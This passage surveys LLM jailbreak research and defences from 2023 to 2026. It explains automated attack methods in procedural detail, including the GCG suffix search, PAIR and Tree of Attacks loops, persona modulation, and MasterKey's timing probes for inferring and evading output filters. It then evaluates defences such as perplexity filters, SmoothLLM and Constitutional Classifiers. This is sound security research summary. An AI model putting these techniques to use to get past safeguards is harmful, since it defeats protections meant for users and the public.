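A prompt changes the weights. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad source, each one multiplies the odds that the text comes from there by roughly e^β. After *n* such sentences the odds are about αe^(β*n*), so they pass one to one when *n* reaches log(1/α)/β. The full theorem states that some prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

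sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε greater than zero. In other words, the whole model comes to behave almost as badly as its worst part.

The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad behaviour much rarer increases it only slightly. Suppose the bad source has a weight of about one in 66 million, so that log(1/α) is 18, and take β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If further training made the bad behaviour a hundred times rarer, the attacker would need about one more sentence. The values of log(1/α) and β used here are at the low end of what Wolf and colleagues estimated, in a later revision, for Meta's Llama models on behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigrants. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and from 5 to 20 for β.

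The researchers extend the result to some ordinary defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, in proportion to its own length. The model's refusals during a conversation have the same effect, which is consistent with Willison's experience that an early refusal made ChatGPT harder to persuade. Having the model write several answers and choosing the best-behaved one increases the required prompt length only by the logarithm of the number of answers.

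Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in a Llama 2 chat model as in the same model before its chat training. They conjecture that this training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit with a prompt, because it separates that behaviour more sharply from the rest.

The theorem is easy to overstate, because much depends on its assumptions:

- A real model has no labelled good and bad parts. For the experiments, the researchers had to stand in for the bad part with a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly.
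- The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad part would write. An outsider who has only a chat window can't sample from that part directly, so the proof leaves open how much work it takes to find such a prompt.
- The model is alone and its weights are fixed. There is no external filter, no limit on the length of the prompt, and no company that closes accounts.
- The bad part must stay bad after every possible prompt. This may be reasonable for a rude character, and it is less clear for a request that requires specialist knowledge.

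The result therefore supports a weak form of the persistence claim, that an attacker can still get an answer that has been made unlikely. It doesn't show how many hours the attacker would need, and it guarantees only bad behaviour, not correct chemistry.

### Answers that were no use to anyone

Most 2023 studies overlooked whether a jailbroken model's answers were useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, noticed this when they tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic. The published example showed an answer to a request for instructions for a homemade explosive, cut off after the first step. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request and read three complete answers. Each began in the same alarming way but continued with advice to plan the project, gather materials and test the result, and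 none contained anything that would help someone build a bomb.

They then designed a stricter test, with 313 requests that major chatbots refused and that had checkable answers. A language model grades each answer, first for whether it is a refusal and then for how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The last two grades are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

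where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction becomes 0.25 and 0.5, for a score of 0.375. A count of non-refusals would make it a full success.

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one. The new grader's scores were only 0.01 too high on average. Its instructions are to give the higher grade when in doubt, so it isn't especially harsh. The stricter judge that Nguyen and colleagues used on their translation attack followed the same grading instructions.

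The test requests also inflated some results. In AdvBench, which Yong and colleagues used, 24 of the 520 instructions ask how to make a bomb, so a single weakness can count many times. One question in the set that Shen and colleagues used asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none.

Some jailbreaks produce useless answers because they make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this by applying jailbreaks to harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the first version of their study, some jailbreaks reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 78% to 35%, even after they excluded replies that chose no valid option. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, a 2024 summary by the same team, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 75% on plain questions and below 15% with every variant of Base64 they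 tried. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the replies presumably chose none of them.

The team found the same effect with Dolphin, an open model whose developer had trained it to answer everything. Jailbreaks could not make Dolphin more compliant, so any change in its scores had to come from a change in its ability. The attacks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Disguising a request so that it looks unlike anything in safety training often also makes it one the model handles less well.

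How much this lowers the 2023 figures depends on how each study counted successes. The largest correction applies to studies that counted every non-refusal as a success, as Yu and colleagues did. Wei and colleagues and Yong and colleagues avoided the worst of the error by reading the answers and classing incoherent or irrelevant ones separately, but neither group graded how useful the answers were. Their percentages measure how often GPT-4 complied. The share of answers that would have helped a criminal was lower, probably much lower for rare languages and Base64. Wei and colleagues' strongest combination, at 94%, also relied on Base64.

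Role-play prompts in plain English probably reduce the quality of answers less than prompts in rare languages do, since the model can answer in the language it handles best. Yong and colleagues noticed that answers obtained with AIM, a role-play prompt, were more detailed than those translated from rare languages.

Souly and colleagues used 37 attacks and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) in their final tests. Bowen and colleagues report that many attacks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2. Some of that gap comes from stricter grading and some from newer models that refused old attacks outright. The published rates can't be converted exactly into the new scores, because Souly and colleagues did not regrade the earlier answers.

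Two methods in which one language model attacks another scored much higher than the rest, none of which averaged more than 0.37 on GPT-4o. But when Souly and colleagues took the best answer to each request from any of the 37 attacks, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three models. Taking the highest of 37 grades raises the average a little, because it also picks out the grader's mistakes. Even so, someone who could try every known method in 2024 could get a specific and convincing answer to nearly every request.

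## Attacks generated by algorithms and language models, July to December 2023

Until the summer of 2023, people devised most jailbreaks themselves, for example by putting a request into a story, a cipher or a language that safety training had barely covered. In the second half of the year, researchers published programs that looked for working prompts automatically. Some used the weights of open models to search for effective strings of tokens, and others had one language model write prompts to attack another. People still had to design these programs, but anyone who could run the code could then try to get a new request past a model's safety training without devising a prompt themselves.

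### Searching for a suffix

In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes an attack that adds a 20-token suffix to a forbidden request and leaves the request itself unchanged. A program chooses the suffix to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. This automates prefix injection, which exploits competing objectives.

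Simply telling a commercial chatbot to start its reply with agreement no longer achieved much, with GPT-3.5 answering 5.7% of requests and GPT-4 answering 13.1%. The opening that the search aimed for had to restate the request as well as agree to it, because a search for agreement alone could produce a suffix that withdrew the question and asked for a joke instead.

Call the request *r*, the suffix *s* and the desired opening *y*. The program looks for the suffix with the lowest loss,

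*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *r*, *s*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole opening after the request and the suffix. This is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each computed after the ones before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is then about 7.2. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 and changes nothing else reduces the loss to about 1.0.

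The difficulty is finding such a suffix. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, there are some 640,000 ways to change a single token. The program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), narrows them down:

1. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and computes the gradient, which estimates how swapping any token in it for any other would change the loss.
2. For each position, it keeps the 256 replacements with the best estimates.
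3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to get the exact loss. The estimates are unreliable by themselves, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a new token is a large one.
4. It makes the best swap and starts again, for 500 rounds.

The search takes 256,000 test runs for a single request. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so the search only works directly on an open model.

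GCG closely resembles an earlier program, AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in each round and tests replacements only there. In tests of whether they could make Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

To get a universal jailbreak, the researchers searched for one suffix that lowered the total loss across 25 requests. They started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They then tested the suffix on 100 new requests from AdvBench, a collection they had compiled for the study. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2. Searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama 2. These rates count any reasonable attempt to comply as a success,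 so they don't show how useful the answers were.

### From open models to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

To attack commercial chatbots, Zou and colleagues also added up the losses across several open models. A suffix that has to work on 25 requests and several models can't depend much on the wording of one request or the weights of one model, so it is more likely to exploit something that other language models share. Researchers who study attacks on image recognition have suggested that such weaknesses are shared because models trained on similar data learn the same useful but fragile patterns.

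The researchers made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They joined the three into a longer fourth suffix. They tried the suffixes on 388 requests that they had not used in the search.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
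| Claude Instant | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

For GPT-4, the study's text also gives 53.6%, which doesn't match its results table. The figures for PaLM 2, the Google model then behind Bard, are inflated compared with the others because the researchers took eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 66.0% rate is therefore based on up to 32 answers per request. The researchers published examples for Bard itself but no success rate.

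Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate against Claude Instant from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it against GPT-4. Running the search for longer could also reduce transfer. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models kept improving. The suffix had apparently started to fit the open models too closely.

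The attack also worked better with some human help. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Claude's chat interface seemed to have an extra filter that checked the user's text before it reached the model. In one published example, the researchers got Claude 2 to comply by first starting a word game that replaced the sensitive terms.

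The newer models in the table resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, which is some evidence against the capability claim. Zou and colleagues warned that this comparison could be misleading, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and in image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and one trained on its outputs. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been unusually vulnerable, and Claude 2 may have looked robust partly because no comparable model had been trained on its answers. Claude Instant is evidence against this explanation, since Vicuna was not trained on its answers either, yet the attacks succeeded on it about as often as on GPT-4.

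Zou and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They expected the published examples to stop working but weren't sure the companies could fix the underlying weakness. Later tests suggest that the companies had some success. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, tried 50 suffixes that worked on Vicuna. None worked on GPT-4, and four worked on GPT-3.5. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that updates may explain this, although suffixes made on a single model may transfer badly. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, found that 4% of suffixes worked on GPT-4 and 57% worked on a newer version of GPT-3.5. Any patches OpenAI made against suffixes were therefore uneven across its models.

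### Language models that write jailbreaks

GCG has practical drawbacks. It took nearly two hours per request on a specialised processor in a test by Chao and colleagues, and most of its suffixes look like scrambled text, which makes them easy to spot. Chao and colleagues wanted readable jailbreaks from a program that needs only the target's answers. Their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), works in a loop:

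1. An attacker model receives the forbidden request, a strategy such as role play or an appeal to authority, and a few examples. It writes a prompt.
2. The program sends this prompt to the target, which does not see any earlier attempts.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer does what the request asked.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets the answer and the verdict, notes what to change and writes a new prompt.

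In the main experiments, PAIR ran 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, for up to 90 prompts per request. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, so PAIR's success seems to come more from trying many different prompts than from learning from refusals. Role play was the most effective strategy, accounting for 82 of the 88 requests that PAIR got Vicuna to answer. The program had largely automated what people on Reddit were already doing.

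The largest change was in how little time and money it took to find a jailbreak. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and less than three cents to find one for Vicuna. It needed 23.7 prompts per success against GPT-4, compared with 10 against Vicuna. Alex Albert had spent about a day on his first GPT-4 jailbreak, though he wanted a single prompt that would work for every question, while PAIR starts a new search for each question.

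PAIR got a later version of GPT-4 to answer 48% of 100 requests. Ten of the most popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat succeeded on an average of 3%. The comparison favours PAIR, which had up to 90 attempts at each request, but it also shows that the well-known prompts rarely worked by that version.

The judge matters even more here than in a test of fixed prompts, because the search stops once the judge accepts an answer. These experiments used Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, as the judge. In a check on 100 answers, it missed 47% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 7% of the failures. The 7% rate evidently doesn't hold for all failures. If it did, Llama Guard would almost certainly accept at least one of the 90 attempts at each request, and every model would appear to break. But PAIR failed on all 100 requests with Claude 2, so Llama Guard must have rejected about 9,000 answers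 in a row. Plain refusals are probably easy to recognise, so false successes are more of a concern with models that give evasive half-answers.

Mehrotra and colleagues turned PAIR's loop into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt the program has kept. A second model discards any that no longer make the forbidden request, since asking for something harmless is the easiest way to avoid a refusal. The program sends the rest to the target, has the answers scored from 1 to 10, and keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. It stops after ten rounds or at the first answer that scores 10.

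Both additions helped against GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of 50 requests and sent 22.5 prompts on average. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and sent 55.4 prompts. With only one variation per round, it succeeded on 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that version up to 40 times per request to make up for its smaller search.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent characters who would willingly give a forbidden answer, such as a propagandist for a request about disinformation. GPT-4 then wrote prompts telling the target model to play them, but didn't use the target's answers to revise those prompts. The researchers had to write one jailbreak by hand to get GPT-4 to help. For each of 43 forbidden subjects, GPT-4 produced 15 prompts,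 and the researchers collected three answers to each prompt. This cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes per subject.

The table gives success rates for the three methods, with the average number of prompts sent to the target in brackets. The figures for PAIR and Tree of Attacks come from Mehrotra and colleagues, who ran both on the same 50 AdvBench requests and later added newer models. The exception is the PAIR figure for Claude 2, which comes from a test by Chao and colleagues.

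| Target | PAIR: requests answered | Tree of Attacks: requests answered | Persona modulation: share of 45 answers per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) | 35.9% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% (37.7) | 76% (23.1) | not tested |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) | 42.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) | not tested |
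| PaLM 2 | 86% (27.6) | 98% (16.2) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 0% or 6%, depending on the set of requests | not tested | 61.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) | not tested |

The last column isn't comparable with the other two, because it counts single answers, while they count requests that succeeded at least once. These prompt counts also aren't comparable with GCG's 256,000 test runs, although Chao and colleagues present PAIR as far more efficient on that basis. PAIR sends every attempt to the company, whereas GCG's runs happen on the attacker's own computer, where no company can observe them, and the finished suffix might need only one message to the chatbot.

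Claude 2's results are the hardest to interpret. It resisted the suffixes and PAIR almost completely, but persona modulation succeeded 61.0% of the time, more often than against GPT-4 or Vicuna. (One passage in the study swaps the rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the results table and summary agree on 61.0%.) The difference is partly because the studies used different kinds of requests. Some of Shah and colleagues' questions sounded innocent, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, but their automatic judge counted the answer as harmful if the character's reply was sexist. Success across the three models was highest for promoting xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%). AdvBench, by contrast, consists mostly of requests for help with harmful acts. The judge also missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the true rates by its own standard were probably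 higher.

Still, Claude 2 had answered only 1.4% of the time without a persona. Claude v1.3 had refused nearly all the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues copied from the internet. Training against familiar characters apparently gave less protection against new ones written by a program.

Shah and colleagues estimate that a person needs one to four hours to write a successful persona prompt by hand, but only 10 to 30 minutes to produce one by correcting GPT-4's drafts. The corrected drafts worked about as well as fully manual prompts and got answers on almost every subject, including some on which the fully automated prompts had done poorly. At the end of 2023, human skill still improved these attacks, but an attacker needed much less of it.

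More capable models were not always better attackers. In PAIR, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time as the attacker, compared with 78% for Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral, both open models. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that the open models were also easier to keep to the required format. This complicates the claim that better models will make better attackers, at least when their developers have trained them to refuse such work.

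### MasterKey and the filters on Bard and Bing Chat

Most of these tests used programming interfaces, which give access to the model without everything a company adds to the public product. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the public chatbots. They inserted 20 questions on four subjects that all the companies prohibited into 85 existing jailbreak prompts and sent each combination ten times. They replaced any mention of ChatGPT in the prompts with the name of the chatbot they were testing.

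The old prompts succeeded only 0.40% of the time on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat, compared with 21.1% on GPT-3.5 and 7.1% on GPT-4. The researchers suspected external filters and looked for them by measuring response times, a technique borrowed from attacks on databases that return no useful error messages. A chatbot takes longer to write a longer answer, so the delay before a refusal gives a clue to when a filter might have stopped it.

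Deng and colleagues timed how Bard and Bing Chat responded to pairs of questions. When a harmless question came before a forbidden one, the refusal took about as long as an ordinary answer. They concluded that neither chatbot filtered the user's input, because a filter would have stopped the request at once. When the forbidden question came first, Bard stopped after little more than a second instead of up to 10, and Bing Chat after less than five seconds instead of up to 20. The researchers also had a chatbot place a prohibited word at a chosen point in its answer, and the response time roughly matched the word's position. They inferred that a program checked the answers for keywords, among other things, as the models generated them.

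The evidence is indirect. A model that refuses without a filter also produces a short answer quickly, so the second test can't distinguish a filter from safety training. The conclusion about Bing Chat also conflicts with the signs of input filtering that Greshake and colleagues noticed a few months earlier. Microsoft may have changed its system between the two studies, or its input check may have detected only some prompts.

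The researchers used their theory of the defence to get past it, whether or not the theory was correct. They rewrote a familiar role-play prompt so that neither the question nor the answer appeared in ordinary spelling, and a keyword check would find nothing to match. They then trained Vicuna-13B in three stages to produce similar prompts. They first trained it on existing jailbreaks and variations written by ChatGPT, then on rewriting one prompt as another, and finally rewarded it for every question and chatbot on which its new prompts succeeded.

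| Chatbot | 85 existing prompts | Same prompts rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.40% | 2.1% | 14.51% |
| Bing Chat | 0.63% | 1.5% | 13.63% |

Deng and colleagues believed these were the first successful jailbreaks of Bard and Bing Chat. Adversa had already reported a jailbreak that worked on both in April, but on much weaker evidence. The new result is based on 850 generated prompts and 20 questions.

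Without the extra training, Vicuna was the worst rewriter and succeeded less than 0.4% of the time on either Bard or Bing Chat. After training, it did better than GPT-4, a far more capable model, so training on the right examples mattered more for this task than general ability.

The results suggest that an external filter can stop nearly all prompts people wrote without it in mind, but protects much less once someone has worked out what it checks. About six of every seven generated prompts still failed on Bard, but a person can send several. If each attempt had an independent 14.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Attempts on the same question aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but a filter with these odds mainly slows down a persistent user.

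Mehrotra and colleagues found something similar when they placed Llama Guard between the attacker and the target models. The filter reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 60% to 39%, but reduced Tree of Attacks' rate only from 90% to 84%. A search that gets the filter's refusals as feedback can look for prompts that get past both the filter and the model. Llama Guard also has only 7 billion parameters, so the experiment shows little about what a stronger filter could do.

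### Images as a way in

A month before GCG appeared, safety training looked as though it might withstand automatic search. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best existing search programs on three open models. The programs changed up to 30 tokens to try to make a model use a particular toxic word or phrase during an ordinary conversation. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without chat or safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna.

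Carlini and colleagues did not take this as evidence that Vicuna was secure, because the programs also failed on test cases they had built in which brute force could find a working input. They predicted that better search methods for text would succeed, and GCG did so within weeks. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both studies.

Their evidence for the prediction came from attacks that used images. Some newer models accept an image along with the text. A separate network converts the image into numbers, which the language model processes much as it processes tokens. An attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a harmful answer, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat. This is far easier than searching for text, because a pixel can be changed by a small amount, while a token can only be replaced with another token. Carlini and colleagues report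 that such images could easily make open models produce text that their training discouraged.

Zou and colleagues found the same thing without using images. Attacks were almost trivial to build when their program adjusted the numbers that represent tokens inside the model instead of the tokens themselves. Ordinary users can't enter such numbers, so this method doesn't threaten a chatbot. But it suggests that the difficulty of finding text that works as an attack had protected these models at least as much as their safety training.

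Carlini and colleagues tested the image attack on open models because OpenAI and Google had not yet given the public access to their image-reading models. Without the weights of a commercial model, an attacker would have to rely on attacks transferring from open models. Still, the experiments supported Vaibhav Kumar's forecast about models that interpret pictures. A stranger could also place a doctored image in a web page or email, so the same technique could be used for indirect prompt injection.

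### What ten years of image recognition suggest

Researchers had been studying attacks of this kind since about 2013, when they found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Over the next ten years, they found such examples for nearly every network they tried. Some changes worked on many pictures, and many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design.

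Many researchers tried to detect the altered pictures before they reached the network, but in 2017 Carlini and David Wagner got past ten such detectors. Zou and colleagues write that these detectors had "universally failed", because attackers could attack the detector and the network together. The most effective defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network and train it to identify the altered pictures correctly. It made networks less accurate on ordinary pictures, required much more computing, and worked only against a narrowly defined kind of change. Few companies used it in their products.

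Zou and colleagues thought this history was a reason to look for alternatives to repairing a finished model. Carlini and colleagues also thought existing safety training, which did not prepare models for optimised inputs, would probably not remove the risk. Both groups included people who had spent years breaking defences, so they knew this history well and may also have been inclined to expect it to repeat.

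The analogy with adversarial examples clearly holds in part. The same mathematics produced the suffixes, one suffix worked on many requests, and some transferred to models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The lesson about testing also applies. A defence that survives the known attacks may only have faced weak ones, as happened with Vicuna in June and July 2023.

In other respects, attackers of chatbots have it easier. An altered picture of a cat must still look like a cat to a person, or the experiment proves nothing, so researchers in that field usually limited the size of the change. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is the only person who sees the prompt and can write anything at all. Adversarial training against small changes to a picture at least has a defined set of inputs to cover, and no comparable boundary exists for text. (A hidden instruction in a document that other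 people read is different, since the attacker may need to keep it inconspicuous.)

But the attacker also has to achieve more with a chatbot than with an image classifier, where one wrong label is enough. The chatbot has to give a useful answer, and GCG optimizes only for its agreement to give one. Souly and colleagues found that the answer that follows may be useless.

Developers can let a chatbot decline strange requests, though this will occasionally annoy an honest user, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture. In 2023, Zou and colleagues listed as an open question whether training a chatbot against suffixes would reduce its general ability, as adversarial training had done with image classifiers.

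The company also sees what people send. Deng and colleagues left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their first test partly because their accounts were suspended after repeated failed jailbreaks. A program like PAIR, which may send 90 versions of the same forbidden request, risks the same response. The risk is much lower for a suffix prepared on an open model, because the company may see only the final attempt.

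## Defences from 2023 to 2026 and the effort of finding a jailbreak

By the end of 2023, a program such as PAIR could find a jailbreak for GPT-4 in a few dozen messages. Companies and academic researchers had begun to publish defences, but most of the early ones stopped few attacks other than those they were designed for.

### Patches and a contest in Las Vegas

The oldest defence is patching, in which a company collects jailbreak prompts that work, then trains the model to refuse them or adds a check that recognises them. This inconveniences honest users very little, since few of them write anything that resembles DAN. But a patch covers only prompts the company has seen, and OpenAI's patch of November 2023 failed against the strongest jailbreak it targeted once someone added spelling mistakes to the prompt.

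Companies therefore had a reason to let outsiders attack their models. In August 2023, eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, opened models to visitors in a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House supported the contest. Each visitor got 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the contest, later reported that 2,244 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations. Judges accepted about 15% of the conversations as successes.

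That percentage is a poor measure of jailbreaking. In some challenges, visitors had to make a model state a falsehood or get a sum wrong, which no developer had trained it to refuse. In others, they had to obtain a credit card number hidden in the model's instructions. The contest gave the developers many examples to train against, but 50 minutes is too short to show what a persistent attacker could do.

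### Filters for improbable text

The suffixes that gradient-based search produced in 2023 look like scrambled text, and a language model can measure how scrambled a text is. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) built a filter on this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. It computes the perplexity of a prompt,

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

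where *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold.

An attacker could try to lower the prompt's perplexity by adding ordinary prose before the suffix. Suppose 20 scrambled tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 follow 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of only about 35. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that checks the prompt in short stretches, so that normal text elsewhere can't lower the suffix's score.

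The filter caught the suffixes. When the researchers changed the search to favour probable tokens as well, they struggled to find suffixes that both passed the filter and worked on the model. But the filter would also have rejected roughly one in ten ordinary prompts, which Jain and colleagues considered far too many for a product. They suggested sending suspicious prompts to a further check instead of blocking them. The filter also offers no protection against jailbreaks in fluent English, including DAN and nearly all the prompts PAIR generates.

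### Random changes to the input

A second defence from that autumn exploits the fact that changing a few characters usually stops a suffix from working but leaves a person's question readable. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets one of the answers that wasn't a refusal.

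Taking a vote across several altered copies makes the defence stronger than using only one. If a suffix has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each copy, independently of the others, the chance that more than half of ten copies produce a forbidden answer is about 0.6%. In the researchers' tests, the suffixes' success rate fell below 1% on several models.

The vote can also help the attacker. If a jailbreak survives in 80% of copies, the same calculation gives it a 97% chance of passing the vote. A long role-play prompt that repeats its instructions in plain English can lose some letters without losing its meaning, so this kind of prompt is the most likely to survive. Random typing errors had already helped attackers against OpenAI's November patch.

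If SmoothLLM makes ten copies of each question, the company has to run the model ten times for every answer. Even honest users then get a reply to a slightly garbled version of what they typed.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers kept proposing defences, and many reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences more rigorously. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that most developers had tested their defences only against old collections of jailbreaks or general search programs not adapted to the defence.

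Their own attacks were adaptive, meaning that a program used the defended model's answers to write better prompts, as PAIR does. One version also retrained the model that wrote the prompts. Another kept the best prompts and had a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Attacks on most of the 12 defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the defences, RPO, adds a protective text optimised against known jailbreaks to the prompt. The retrained attacker got past it 98% of the time and a gradient-based search 96%.

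Two other defences try to stop prompt injection by making the user's task more prominent. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The standard attacks in a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors in judging can't explain the difference.

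The study strongly supports the view that a low success rate against known attacks is poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside the separate question of how much work an attack takes. They gave the attacker ample computing power, as is normal in security research, and wrote that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours. Such a defence might still satisfy a company that mainly wants to stop amateurs.

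They also tested each defence alone, but a commercial chatbot may combine several. Human skill still mattered in 2025. The researchers describe automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive, and write that human experts routinely do better, whereas simple programs had long beaten people at fooling image classifiers.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

The 12 defences did not include the filters that Anthropic had presented in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier here is a smaller language model that reads a text and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic builds its classifiers in four steps:

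1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, the Cisco researcher Aman Priyanshu gives the example that Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas.
2. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers on both sides of each rule.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.
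4. Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second gives a new estimate after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The third step addresses mismatched generalisation, the weakness that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. If the training examples include a forbidden request in Zulu or in a cipher, the classifier may recognise it in those forms. When a new danger appears, staff can add a written rule and generate new examples instead of waiting for real attacks.

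Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. To qualify, a single method had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. This comes close to counting against the persistence claim, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power to be useful.

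Anthropic then made the classifiers less strict. Of 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, Claude failed to block 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate for harmless conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

At a 4.4% success rate, an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed, but a universal jailbreak has to work more than once. Anthropic tested this in February 2025 with a public challenge that had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

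Mrinank Sharma, who led the team, had already said that he did not consider the system bulletproof. Communications of the ACM quotes him as saying, "If the amount of effort is high enough, that deters a lot of people."

### A cheaper successor

In January 2026, Anthropic published a second version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first version judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could get past it by arranging a conversation in which neither looked dangerous alone. The new classifier reads the answer together with the request.

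Reading both takes more computing, so Anthropic added a first check that needs much less. As the main model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text, and a simple formula can use those numbers to estimate roughly how dangerous the conversation is. Only conversations with high scores go to the classifier that takes more computing. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because they lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

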